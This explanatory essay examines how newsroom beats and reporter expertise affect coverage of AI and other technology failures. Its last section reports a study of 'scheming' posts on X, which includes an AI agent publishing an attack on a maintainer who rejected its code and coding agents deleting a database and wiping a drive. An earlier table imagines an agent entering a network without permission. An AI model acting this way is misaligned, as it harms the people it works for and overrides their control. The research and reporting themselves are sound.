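# How newsroom beats and expertise shape coverage of failures in new technologies

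## What news beats are and what counts as an AI incident

News organisations divide their work into beats, which are topics, institutions or regions that a reporter covers regularly, such as health, the central bank or the Middle East. Beats largely determine which reporter hears of an event first, whom that reporter calls, and what kind of explanation comes to mind. This matters most when a failure is unfamiliar, as the failures of a new technology nearly always are the first time they happen.

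A newsroom can make two kinds of error when covering such failures. A missed failure is a real one that its journalists ignore, dismiss or report late. A false alarm is a story that reports a failure that did not happen, or describes a failure as something it was not.

Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. Suppose a newsroom receives 200 tips a year about artificial intelligence (AI) systems going wrong, and 20 of them are true. If the editors print any tip that comes from one credible person, they might run 18 of the 20 true stories and 36 of the 180 false ones, so two thirds of what they print would be wrong. If they require a second, independent confirmation, the false stories might fall to 4, but the true ones might fall to 10, because many real failures have only one witness who is willing to talk. To reduce both errors at once, the newsroom has to get better at telling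 true tips from false ones, which depends on what its reporters know and whom they can ask.

### How a beat works

Accounts of how beats began differ. Magin and Maurer (2019), in *Beat Journalism and Reporting*, say they were invented in the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, when newspapers were becoming a mass product and their owners wanted more efficient work. A WNYC Studios programme credits Charles E. Chapin, an editor in Joseph Pulitzer's newspaper chain who wanted an advantage over the rival Hearst papers. Reich, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing news beat structures across 13 countries*, say beats began almost two hundred years ago. The earlier date may refer to the first reporters with a fixed beat, and the later one to whole newsrooms organised that way.

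The sociologist Herbert Gans described beats in *Deciding What's News* (1979), after fieldwork at two American television networks and two news magazines. His account centers on efficiency. Reporters have little time, so they look for the most usable news from the fewest people. Someone who supplies a good story gets another call, and after enough calls becomes a regular source. This favors officials, because interviewing one spokesperson can save the reporter from interviewing the rest of an agency. Gans used the same reasoning to explain why new policies got more coverage than the effects of old ones. A reporter could cover an announcement with one interview but needed many to cover the effects. Similarly, a technology product launch comes with a spokesperson, but nobody has the job of describing a fault that a thousand scattered users have each encountered once.

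Reporters can struggle to find people outside their usual circle. Gans describes a network reporter who needed to find unemployed people for a film about unemployment. She did not want to approach strangers on street corners, and the local unemployment office would not give her names. After a week of failure, a colleague remembered a letter from an unemployed viewer that mentioned a congressman, who then supplied the names.

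Regular contact can also make reporters less willing to publish what they know. In the extreme case, called source capture, a reporter loses independence from the sources the beat depends on. The Washington reporters whom Gans studied got inside information from the agencies they covered, and they sometimes held back their most sensational stories to keep getting it. But once every reporter on a beat had the same story, they all had to run it, because an angry editor was worse than an angry source. If Gans is right, a failure is most likely to stay out of the paper when only one beat reporter knows about it.

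A story that gets through all this still has to compete for space. Gans found that a scandal in a public agency always interested editors, but a scandal inside a profession or an academic discipline was much harder to sell to them because they had a lay audience in mind. Editors also tired of sources who appeared too often. In 1975 the top editors of *Newsweek* hung up a map of a fictitious island to which they "banished" such sources, normally for a year. This does little harm when the source is a talkative politician, but it can do harm when the source is an engineer who keeps giving the same warning because nobody has fixed the fault.

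Some failures don't fall within any reporter's beat. For example, a county's new software might wrongly stop payments to disabled residents. The technology reporter covers the companies that make software, the health reporter covers hospitals, the local reporter covers council meetings and the political reporter covers the minister. Each might hear part of what happened, but each part looks like an ordinary complaint, so the failure goes unreported even though no reporter was careless.

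A newsroom can miss a failure that its own reporters have already noticed. Gans's example is the Vietnam War, which is very different from a software fault but shows how this can happen. Many reporters in Saigon doubted that the war could be won well before the Tet offensive of 1968. Their editors in New York gave their reports less weight, partly because the reporters were young and partly because the editors thought them too close to the bloodshed to see the whole war. According to several press observers cited by Gans, senior reporters in Washington, whose sources were officials, passed on the government's view of the war. After Tet, several news organisations sent senior people to see for themselves, and almost all of these people began to question whether the war could be won.

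### What reporters know

Gans sorted reporters in two ways at once. One division was between beat reporters and general reporters, who cover everything that falls outside a beat. The other was between specialists and generalists, and here he was strict: only reporters on a "substantive" beat, meaning a topic such as science, law, education or the economy, were true specialists. Later scholars turned this into a ranking of three levels, which Reich and colleagues summarise:

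- Topic specialists have the most knowledge of what they cover, though even they range widely. Gans pointed out that a reporter who specialises in the natural sciences is a generalist again when the story is about social science.
- Regional reporters come next. They know a place and its people, but so many subjects come up there that they remain generalists about nearly all of them.
- General assignment reporters have the least. They arrive, in Gans's phrase, "like tourists, albeit in their own culture".

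The ranking is by knowledge and does not apply to independence. A general reporter owes the sources nothing and will not need them next week. But Gans observed that general reporters, knowing nobody, go straight to people in authority, who can manage a reporter who knows too little to ask searching questions. Using an outsider therefore does not cure source capture. The title of specialist also does not guarantee knowledge, since editors could assign a general reporter to a topic beat they knew nothing about, and the reporter learned the topic only after some time in the job.

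The best recent count of specialist and generalist reporters comes from Reich and colleagues, who examined one leading quality daily in each of 13 countries between January and August 2023. They interviewed news executives and checked the answers against staff lists, bylines and other records. Topic specialists made up 62% of the journalists and generalists 38%. The generalists include foreign and local reporters as well as general assignment reporters, in line with Gans's view that a region is too varied for anyone to specialise in. Elsewhere, the same paper defines a specialist as anyone with a regular topic or region, which would make the share of specialists higher.

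Specialists made up a similar share of the journalists at small (67%), medium (63%) and large (61%) papers. But the "small" papers in this study employ 100 to 200 journalists, far more than most local papers do.

These findings can't be generalised to all news. Reich and colleagues chose elite papers partly because such papers have the most finely divided beats, and they note that these papers were always more specialised than television and the popular press. In Gans's day, television had only a handful of topic beats. The 13 papers were also hand-picked, mostly from richer countries. A reader who learns about a technological failure from a local station or regional website is probably relying on a newsroom with a share of specialists far below 62%, though the study includes no estimate of how far below.

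A count of beats also does not measure expertise. Reich and colleagues leave open whether more topic beats bring more knowledge, and they raise the possibility that very narrow beats, such as health economics and climate policy, give reporters tunnel vision. Expertise is hard to measure partly because the term covers at least three abilities, and a reporter can have one without the others.

The first kind of expertise is knowing the subject, such as how a language model produces text or how a hospital decides which patient to see first. The second is knowing how to test evidence by asking whether a document is genuine, whether a witness was in a position to see what happened, what a percentage is a percentage of, and what else could have caused the same result. The third is knowing whom to ask. Suppose a hospital worker sends a newspaper a screenshot in which an AI tool gives a dangerous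 instruction. A reporter who knows the subject can judge whether such a tool could produce that answer. A reporter who knows how to test evidence will ask for the full record of the exchange, since whoever took the screenshot may have cropped out the request that provoked the answer. A reporter who knows whom to ask can get the hospital's head of computing on the telephone the same afternoon.

Beats most dependably build the third ability, knowing where and how to get information. Magin and Maurer count this among the undeniable advantages of beat reporting. Subject knowledge grows more slowly, and some of the magazine writers Gans met spent six months or a year at a professional or graduate school to speed it up. Skill in testing evidence seems the least tied to any beat. An investigative or court reporter may have more of it than a technology reporter who has spent ten years covering product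 launches. Whether specialists write better stories is a separate question that researchers can test.

### Incidents, hazards and test findings

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what an AI "incident" is, so a reporter who finds something wrong with an AI system still has to decide what to call it. Two definitions matter most for the press because each determines what goes into a large public catalogue that draws mainly on news reports.

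One definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) distinguishes actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, and property includes a firm's money and reputation. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss.

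The other comes from the AI Incident Database. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, October 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. A system is implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the damage. If a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, that is near harm, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually is not. Harm that has yet to occur, or that nobody has yet detected, is classed separately as an "issue".

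According to the slides of the AI Incident Database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), the database's founders chose the word "incident" because "accident" and "failure" would have excluded intentional harm, while "hazard" and "threat" did not sound enough like events.

Neither vocabulary has a separate category for test findings, meaning behaviour that appeared only in an experiment set up to look for it. Atherton and McGregor by default exclude model errors that occur only in testing, and they classify a paper about a theoretical weakness as an issue. Under the OECD's wording, a test finding could count as a hazard if the danger it reveals is plausible enough.

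Some invented cases show how far the two schemes agree. All but the last concern an AI tool that decides which emergency patients a hospital sees first.

| What happened | Under Perset and Aranda's definitions | Under Atherton and McGregor's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks a woman with blood poisoning as low priority; she waits four hours and loses a kidney | Incident | Incident |
| The tool makes the same mistake, but a passing nurse sees how ill she looks and fetches a doctor | Hazard | Incident, as near harm |
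| The tool makes the same mistake, and its own built-in check catches it at once | Probably a hazard | Usually not an incident |
| Researchers feed the tool 500 made-up patient records, and it ranks 40 urgent cases as low priority | Possibly a hazard | An issue, or outside the database |
| An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, enters a stranger's company network without permission and damages nothing | Unclear | Incident, as unauthorised access |

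Journalists will most often meet the kind of disagreement seen in the nurse's case. One catalogue counts the event as an incident and the other counts it as a hazard, so the number of "AI incidents" can double in one but not the other. The schemes also differ in how they handle unproven claims. Atherton and McGregor accept allegations and tell their editors to mark them as such, whereas Perset and Aranda refer to events that lead to harm and do not address what to do while the facts are in dispute.

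The OECD's separation of harm from near misses is the more useful of the two for judging news coverage, because readers want to know whether anyone got hurt. It needs one addition, for the last row of the table. An AI system that enters a stranger's network has acted on a real system, so "hazard" is too weak a word even if the owner lost nothing. An AI incident is therefore an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm, or in which the system acted on real people or systems without permission. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly have led to an incident but did not. By these definitions, the nurse's case and the built-in check are both hazards, and the 500 made-up records are a test finding.

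Mislabelling can lead a newsroom to exaggerate a failure or to overlook it. A reporter who writes about the 500 records as though patients had been harmed raises a false alarm, even if every number is right. An editor who rejects the story because "it was only a test" may miss a fault that later injures someone. Atherton and McGregor similarly warn their own editors against setting the threshold so high that only severe injury counts, or so low that every software defect does.

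The catalogues also sometimes mix these categories. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or had failed to discourage it. Of the 12 entries that fully matched, six concerned individual people, three were composite accounts of a wider pattern, and three reported safety tests. At the time of their study, the database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Different collection methods explain some of that gap, probably more than different definitions do. A reporter who quotes any of these totals should name the catalogue and say whether the total includes near misses.

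## Choosing who reports the story: specialists and generalists compared

An editor who gets a tip that an AI system has gone wrong usually chooses between a specialist in the topic and a generalist to report it. Few researchers have tested the common assumption that the specialist will do better, and the best direct comparison is about medicine and dates from 2010.

### The Australian medical stories

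*Does It Matter Who Writes Medical News Stories?* (Wilson, Robertson and colleagues, 2010) analysed 1,337 stories that made claims about a treatment, procedure or diagnostic test. Twelve Australian news outlets ran them between February 2004 and March 2009, and Media Doctor Australia, a website that reviews health journalism, assessed them all. Two reviewers from a pool of 15 volunteers, including clinicians, researchers and journalists, rated each story independently on ten criteria and then settled their disagreements.

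Four of the criteria require a story to explain practical matters: how new the treatment is, whether patients can get it, what the alternatives are and what it costs. Three require it to describe the evidence and the harms, and to put numbers on the benefits. The rest cover the reporter's conduct: consulting independent experts, not relying on a press release, and not "disease mongering", which means making an ordinary condition sound like an illness. A story's score is the percentage of applicable criteria it satisfied.

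Wilson and colleagues classified the writers by looking up each byline on Google. They counted writers with no visible specialty as general journalists, and health, medical and science reporters as health journalists. They put the eight health journalists who had ten or more stories on the website in a separate group of "specialist health journalists".

| Who wrote the story | Stories | Average score | Points above unbylined stories, adjusted for outlet |
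|---|---|---|---|
| No byline | 320 | 44.1% | (baseline) |
| General journalists | 193 | 44.8% | 0.1 |
| Overseas media | 39 | 50.6% | 1.2 |
| News agencies | 415 | 54.9% | 7.5 |
| Other health journalists | 142 | 56.2% | 8.1 |
| Specialist health journalists | 228 | 59.6% | 12.5 |

The last column adjusts for outlet, because broadsheet newspapers scored well whoever was writing, and part of the specialists' lead might be due to where they work. The adjustment reduces their lead over general journalists from 14.8 points to 12.4, so the outlet accounts for about a sixth of it.

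When all ten criteria apply, each is worth ten points, so a difference of 12.4 points is a little over one criterion. A typical specialist's story satisfied six of the ten, and a typical generalist's satisfied four or five. An editor who assigned a specialist instead of a generalist might get a story that also mentions what the drug costs. That is an improvement, but a typical specialist's story still failed four criteria.

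Scores varied more between outlets than between categories of author. The best outlet averaged 26.1 points more than the worst, while the gap between the best and worst categories of author was 15.5 points. But two television current affairs programmes account for much of the gap between outlets. Without them, the gap among newspapers and websites is 17.3 points, about the same as for authors.

Most of the specialists' advantage seems to come from simply having the beat. Even health journalists with fewer than ten stories on the website scored 8.1 points above the baseline. Agency stories did nearly as well, so an editor with no health reporter would have done better to buy an agency story than to send a generalist. But an editor can't do that when the failure is at the local hospital and no agency has written about it.

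### Why the gap may mislead

The top score comes from eight specialists, who wrote 28 or 29 stories each, while 143 general journalists wrote fewer than two each. The statistical model allowed for differences between outlets but not between individual writers. Two or three unusually good reporters could have raised the whole group's score, so the margin of error for the specialists' lead over unbylined stories (8.9 to 16.2 points) is probably too narrow.

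The data are also observational, since nobody assigned the same story to a specialist and a generalist and compared the results. Specialists may have chosen treatments backed by a proper clinical trial and left the miracle diets to others, which would account for some of their lead. Wilson and colleagues also do not report hiding the bylines from the reviewers, some of whom worked in journalism.

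A bigger problem for studying failures is that the score measures how completely a story covers a treatment. *Media Reporting of Health Interventions* (Wilson, Bonevski and colleagues, 2009) breaks down the scores of 1,230 stories from the same website by criterion. In the later part of the study period, 89% of stories avoided disease mongering and 83% dealt properly with the treatment's novelty, but only 18% gave a satisfactory account of its harms. Describing harms is the criterion closest to noticing a failure, and it had the lowest pass rate of the ten. Neither paper gives the pass rate for harms by type of author, so the specialists may have had no advantage there.

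Reviewers also cannot score a story that never ran. The 2009 paper describes how two television programmes promoted the Dore Program, a treatment for learning disorders, with words like "cure" and "groundbreaking", which reviewers could mark down. The business then went into receivership and left its clients out of pocket, and neither programme had covered the collapse when the paper came out.

### Keeping weak stories out

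Specialists also do work that no rating of published stories can measure. Leask, Hooker and King (2010), in *Media coverage of health issues*, interviewed 16 Australian journalists who had covered bird flu, seven of them specialist health or medical reporters. The others were about as senior, so rank does not explain the differences. The specialists had more technical knowledge, better contacts and more power in the newsroom. They chose many of their own stories, which supports the suspicion that specialists in the rating study had better material.

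Specialists used the same power to stop stories. One newspaper medical reporter thought it a good day's work to "keep three really crap stories out of the paper", and said this could take a lot of effort when someone senior was excited about one. Specialists also corrected their colleagues. A generalist radio reporter said that mistakes get repeated until a specialist sends a note to the whole organisation. This is better evidence than specialists' praise of their own work, because it comes from someone who receives the notes.

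If these accounts are right, a specialist prevents false alarms in colleagues' stories as well as their own. But nobody checked whether the three stories were weak. A reporter with the authority to kill a bad story can just as easily kill a good one, and the missed failure would leave no trace. Leask and colleagues saw some reason to worry, because the medical reporters tended to treat a possible pandemic as a problem for antiviral drugs and vaccines, and gave less thought to quarantine, social distancing or the regulation of farming and trade. A specialist who has already decided what kind of problem something is will probably find tips about other kinds less convincing.

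### Whether specialists are right more often

Completeness is a poor measure of accuracy, and accuracy is hard to measure directly because researchers seldom learn for certain what happened. Merger rumours are an exception because researchers can check whether a takeover bid followed. Ahern and Sosyura (2015), in *Rumor Has It*, traced 501 merger rumours from 2000 to 2011 back to the first article that reported each. They counted a rumour as accurate if the company received a public bid within a year, which happened in 167 cases (33%). They also collected the age, education and specialty of the 382 journalists who broke the stories.

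Rumours were more likely to come true when the journalist was older, had a degree in journalism or specialised in the target company's industry. Rumours about large, well-known companies were less likely to come true, apparently because newspapers will print weaker material about them. This matters when a tip concerns a famous AI company. The newspaper's circulation, age, ownership and location made no significant difference. The merger study covered mostly large newspapers and included nothing like the two television programmes, so this finding need not contradict the Australian results.

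Ahern and Sosyura's study is the nearest thing to a measurement of false alarms by type of reporter, and it favours specialists. But it covers only published rumours, so a reporter who printed one safe rumour a year and ignored twenty true ones would look excellent. Specialists may also be more accurate because bankers bring them the true rumours. Bankers often want a deal to leak, whereas a company whose product has just hurt someone usually wants to keep that quiet, so this part of the advantage may not carry over to technological failures.

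An experiment could avoid both problems. Researchers would write twenty tips, some true and some false, and give the same set to a few hundred specialists and generalists. They would then record how many true and false tips each group pursued and what each group said caused the reported failures. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. Finding participants should be possible, since Riemann and Ehrlich recruited 412 German-speaking journalists for *Up or Out?* (2026), an experiment on how audience figures affect which articles stay visible after publication.

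Recent research has instead examined what a beat reporter's expertise consists of. *Four Research Methods for Studying Journalists' Knowledge and Expertise* (Reich, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called news sorting, and *Journalism* published an exploratory study of it, *What is beat expertise?*, in November 2025. Zvi Reich explained the procedure in Hayadan's *The expertise of the National Science Foundation*. Military, economic and political reporters in Israel each get a pack of cards, each with the headline of a story they recently wrote. They sort the cards by how much subject knowledge the story needed, then by how hard the information was to get. The method uses cards because experts find it difficult to describe what they do automatically, and without the cards a reporter tends to recite a prepared answer.

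Reporters' rankings of their own work cannot show that the work was right, so news sorting does not settle who should get the tip. Its two rankings still help an editor separate how hard a story is to understand from how hard it is to get. A public technical report on a software fault can be easy to get but hard to understand, while the reverse can be true of a hospital's private list of patients harmed by the software.

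### When two beats could claim the story

A failure in an AI system often falls under two beats, so the editor may have to choose between specialists. If a school district's software wrongly accuses pupils of cheating, both the technology reporter and the education reporter could claim the story. The closest evidence comes from Washington State's capital, where the question was whether the political reporters based at the legislature or someone else should cover a bill.

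The Center for Journalism, Media & Democracy's *Statehouse Journalism in Transition* (2025) analysed coverage of one state's 2023 legislative session by news organisations that had a full-time statehouse reporter. People other than statehouse reporters wrote about a third of the stories. The political communication scholar Matthew Powers credits that third to education, housing and environment reporters in Nieman Lab's summary of the research, *Is statehouse reporting set for a revival?* (2025). But by the center's own figures, general-assignment reporters wrote just under a fifth of all stories, so topic specialists wrote about a seventh at most.

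About 40% of the specialists' stories explained a trend or policy in depth, almost twice the rate for statehouse reporters. The specialists were also twice as likely as the statehouse reporters to include non-profits, activists and community groups. General-assignment reporters used fewer sources, and nearly three quarters of their stories were plain accounts of a recent event. Editors often sent them to cover emotive subjects, such as a bill on the alcohol limit for drivers that got a great deal of attention despite having little chance of passing.

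Yet the general-assignment reporters were also twice as likely as the statehouse reporters to include activists and non-profits. The general-assignment reporters had little knowledge of the topic, so that can't explain the difference. It seems more likely that reporters from outside an institution talk to more people outside it. The depth probably comes from expertise or, as the center suggests, from looser deadlines. If the same holds for technology, the technology reporter, whose regular sources work at AI companies, is like the statehouse reporter. The education reporter is more likely to know the accused pupils' teachers and parents.

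A beat reporter may also be new to the beat. Full-time statehouse reporters in Washington had a median of two years' experience, compared with 17 years for those who had left.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The clearest case of a specialist finding what others could not involves software, though not AI. In October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. About a week later, Boeing told airlines that a flight control system seemed to have malfunctioned. The system, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), automatically pushed the plane's nose down to prevent a stall, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. In The Pulitzer Prizes' *'Former Boeing People' and Readers 'Were Universally Angry'*, Dominic Gates, the aerospace reporter at *The Seattle Times*, recalls that this shocked the entire aviation press, and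 that every major trade and national outlet set out to learn what had happened.

Gates had an advantage over them because he already knew engineers who worked on safety certification in Seattle, some for Boeing and some for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. At first they had only second-hand information. He learned that many FAA staff who had helped certify the plane had not heard of MCAS until the crash, because the agency had delegated most of the work to Boeing. One of the engineers then mentioned a number that did not match.

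Boeing disclosed in a bulletin after the crash that MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees, but its safety analysis for the FAA had put the figure at 0.6 degrees. Gates's article, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb*, explains that the difference was serious because the tail could move just under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, and MCAS could start again each time the pilots corrected it. At 2.5 degrees, two uncorrected activations were enough to push the nose down as far as it would go.

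The number also affected how much protection MCAS needed. Engineers classify a fault by its worst likely result. A "major" failure, which could distress people on board but not kill them, must have a probability below one in 100,000, and a single sensor is usually reliable enough for that. A "hazardous" failure, which could kill a few people, must be below one in 10 million and typically requires two separate inputs. Boeing's analysis, which assumed 0.6 degrees, rated an MCAS fault as major in normal flight and hazardous in an extreme manoeuvre. MCAS nevertheless relied on one sensor, which gave a wrong reading on the Lion Air flight.

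Boeing's bulletin gave the 2.5 figure for any reporter to read. To recognize the problem with it, a reporter needed a source who had read the safety analysis, and enough knowledge of certification to understand that a wrong figure in that analysis could undermine the plane's approval. Gates had both, but he did not publish on the engineer's word alone. He waited several more months, until a source met him in secret and showed him the passage.

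Gates sent his findings to Boeing and the FAA on March 6, 2019, ahead of planned publication on March 17. On March 10 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, and killed 157 people. Gates argued the next day that the paper might have to hold the story, because the second crash could have a different cause. Later that week an aviation expert told him that the tail in the wreckage was in the full nose-down position, and the story ran on the planned date. National outlets, including Fortune (2019), then reported the flaws second-hand from *The Seattle Times*.

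Much of this account comes from Gates himself, who won a Pulitzer Prize for the work, so it calls for some caution. Boeing said at the time that the article contained "significant mischaracterizations", but Gates says the company never disputed a published detail. The fix Boeing was preparing supports his account. It made MCAS use two sensors, limited how far it could move the tail and let it act only once. Gates told the interviewer in KLCC's *'Seattle Times' Questions Certification Process Of Boeing's 737 Max* (2019) that those were the three flaws he had reported.

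The case is weaker evidence for specialists in general. Many other aviation reporters pursued the same question without getting the document, so Gates probably got it because he had long known the particular engineers who certified planes. None of the specialists had found MCAS before it contributed to a crash. Careful checking also took time, and Gates knew about the discrepancy well before the second crash, though nobody can say whether an earlier article would have grounded the planes. Boeing already knew about the flaws, and Gates later reported in *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* that the company was still defending the design to the FAA seven weeks after the first crash.

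Gates's editors also added several reporters to the story, only one of whom had any experience of aviation. They searched LinkedIn and social media and phoned anyone with a connection. One of them identified a secret source, whom Gates then dealt with himself. In May 2019 Gates and one of these reporters, Mike Baker, reported on pressure inside Boeing after interviewing more than a dozen current and former engineers. The company had removed one senior engineer from the programme after he insisted on stricter tests of the fire-suppression system around the engines.

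### What the editor can do

Suppose a nurse writes to a regional newspaper that her hospital's new AI tool recommended giving a child ten times the correct dose of a drug. The hospital says the tool is working normally.

The health reporter is the natural choice. She knows which doses are dangerous and whom to call in the pharmacy, and she may remember similar errors from before the hospital had the tool and so question whether the AI caused this one. The Australian ratings and the merger rumours both support sending her. But she needs the hospital's cooperation for next month's stories, and specialists sometimes believe trusted sources who are wrong, as happened with laboratory leaks.

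A generalist may be the only reporter free that afternoon. He has no relationship with the hospital to protect, and if the Washington findings carry over, he is more likely than a reporter attached to the institution to look for the family. But he will have trouble judging what people tell him. The Jerusalem Post's *Will Israeli journalists need to change how they report the news?* describes a study in which Reich and Oded Jackman questioned a panel of 31 journalists and outside experts about the skills reporters need. They observe that editors value generalists for their versatility, but that this versatility comes with a growing dependence on expert sources. In this case, the nearest expert probably works for the hospital or the company that sold it the tool. A generalist is a better choice once the hospital has admitted the error and the remaining work is to describe what happened.

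An investigative reporter makes sense if the proof is in a record that the hospital will not release, such as the tool's log for that night. This work is too slow for a newsroom to expect a busy beat reporter to fit it in. Washington's statehouse reporters published ten investigative stories in the 2023 session, and many of them blamed a lack of time, since most were their employer's only reporter there. But an investigator who does not cover the beat may not know which record to ask for. Gates knew which record to look for because an engineer who trusted him had told him what was in it.

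For a tip like the nurse's, which is hard both to understand and to prove, the best choice is to pair a specialist with a colleague who is good at getting and testing evidence. The colleague can pursue the log while the specialist works out whether the dose could have hurt the child. The colleague can also make the calls that would damage the specialist's relationship with the hospital. Each can correct the other's most likely mistake. If the specialist thinks the tip is worthless, she has to explain why to somebody who doesn't share her assumptions. If her colleague is excited about a harmless quirk of the software, she can tell him so before the story runs.

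The merger study gives this some indirect support. Ahern and Sosyura counted an article as expert if any of its authors specialised in the industry, and 38% of the articles with bylines had more than one author. Their result therefore needs only one specialist on the story. It does not show that a pair beats a specialist working alone, and no study seems to have tested that. The *Seattle Times* team is only one example, and it is famous because it succeeded.

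Two reporters also cost twice as much as one, and many local newsrooms have no specialist to put in the pair. It is cheaper to have the generalist report the story and a specialist, borrowed from a sister paper if necessary, spend an hour on it before the first calls and another hour on the draft. The medical reporters whom Leask and colleagues interviewed already did some of this by passing the names of good experts to junior colleagues. Some newsrooms set up permanent AI teams, but an editor who gets a tip today has to work with her existing staff.

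## Finding failures that nobody has announced

The nurse with the faulty hospital tool wrote to a newspaper, but most people who run into a faulty AI system never do, and many don't know that an AI system was involved. A newsroom that waits for tips therefore hears about a small and unrepresentative selection of failures, as does anyone who relies on a catalogue compiled from news coverage.

### Where failures drop out

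Mengesha and colleagues describe the route from a harm to an entry in a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. Suppose a lender's AI system wrongly turns down a loan applicant. The harm first has to be detectable, but a wrong refusal looks like a right one. Someone must then attribute it to AI, which the applicant can't do if she believes a clerk read her form. A record of the decision has to exist and survive, and it has to reach someone who will report it. A database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit that database's definition of an incident.

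Losses compound from one filter to the next. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 6,400 people, and half of the remaining cases get through each filter. Then 3,200 people notice that something is wrong, 1,600 of them suspect the software, 800 have a record, and 400 get it to someone who reports it. The database picks up 200 of those reports and accepts 100, or one in 64 of the original cases.

Real losses are uneven because some kinds of failure are likely to be lost at nearly every filter. Suppose there are six filters and 6,400 dramatic failures, each with a 90% chance of passing each filter, along with 6,400 dull ones whose chance is 30%. The database will contain about 3,400 of the dramatic failures and 5 of the dull ones, making the dramatic kind look about 700 times as common.

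According to Mengesha and colleagues, the incidents most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic, new and clearly caused by AI. They affect consumers, and the victim is an individual who speaks English, has resources and complains loudly. Incidents are also more likely to be recorded if they involve a regulated industry or a fashionable subject. The researchers' examples include an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral and forces the company to make a statement, and a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates.

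Cases of algorithmic bias that come out through a lawsuit have a middling chance of being covered. Slow harms spread thinly over poor or remote people, in fields where nobody has to keep records, have the worst chance. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single borrower can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has noticed the pattern. This ranking is a reasoned judgement, because measuring how often each kind of case gets covered would require counting the ones that never surfaced.

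### Why the databases can't check the press

Most research on AI incidents draws on three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues combined 9,705 entries from all three and represented each by one media article.

The OECD monitor uses a language model to sort clusters of articles from a news service into incidents, hazards and irrelevant events. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit incidents. By the time Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors read about an incident and pass the article on, though some run keyword searches or look at foreign-language sources.

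The databases are a poor test of how much journalism misses, because an incident that no outlet covered seldom gets into them. A researcher who used them to measure what share of AI incidents get into the news would find that nearly all do. The number of incidents recorded over time could also rise if newspapers hired twice as many AI reporters, even if AI systems failed no more often.

Having several databases doesn't solve this. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two independent lists. If one list has 200 cases, the other has 100, and 50 cases are on both, then the first list seems to catch about half of all cases, so the total is about 400. But two lists drawn from the same newspapers will overlap more. If they share 80 cases instead of 50, the estimate falls to 250, which leaves out 150 cases.

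A database's collection method also affects what a reporter will find in it. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, taking 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Some of the difference may come from how they removed duplicates, but a reporter who searched only the AI Incident Database would get a very different idea of the problem.

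### Searching what users post

Finding failures that the news has missed requires material that journalists did not produce. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X (formerly Twitter) for "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers do not share. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction, that was covert or served such goals but not both.

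The search covered October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain either a word related to scheming or an expression of shock, and include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The last condition mattered most because it favoured posts with a transcript over posts with only an opinion.

| Stage | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
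| Posts left after a cheap language model removed the plainly irrelevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The researchers told the first model to keep anything doubtful and the second to assume an ordinary error unless the evidence suggested otherwise. A score of 5 meant that the post had clear evidence and a mundane explanation was less likely than a scheming-related one, though the evidence might be partial or the behaviour minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so the total depends heavily on the cutoff the researchers chose. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

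An AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later released its instructions, which contained no explicit direction to do anything like this. In other cases, coding agents destroyed a database with two and a half years of students' work and wiped a drive that held years of photographs and client work.

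To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So the model rates posts about as well as an expert does, but even an expert can't tell from a screenshot alone whether somebody faked it. The researchers looked into the background of some cases and suggest also contacting the people who posted, which a newspaper would have to do before printing any of the cases.

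Intent is even harder to establish than authenticity. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood. A reporter can leave intent open, because deleting the files without permission was an AI incident whatever the reason. "AI agent wipes user's drive" is a safer headline than one that says the agent was plotting.

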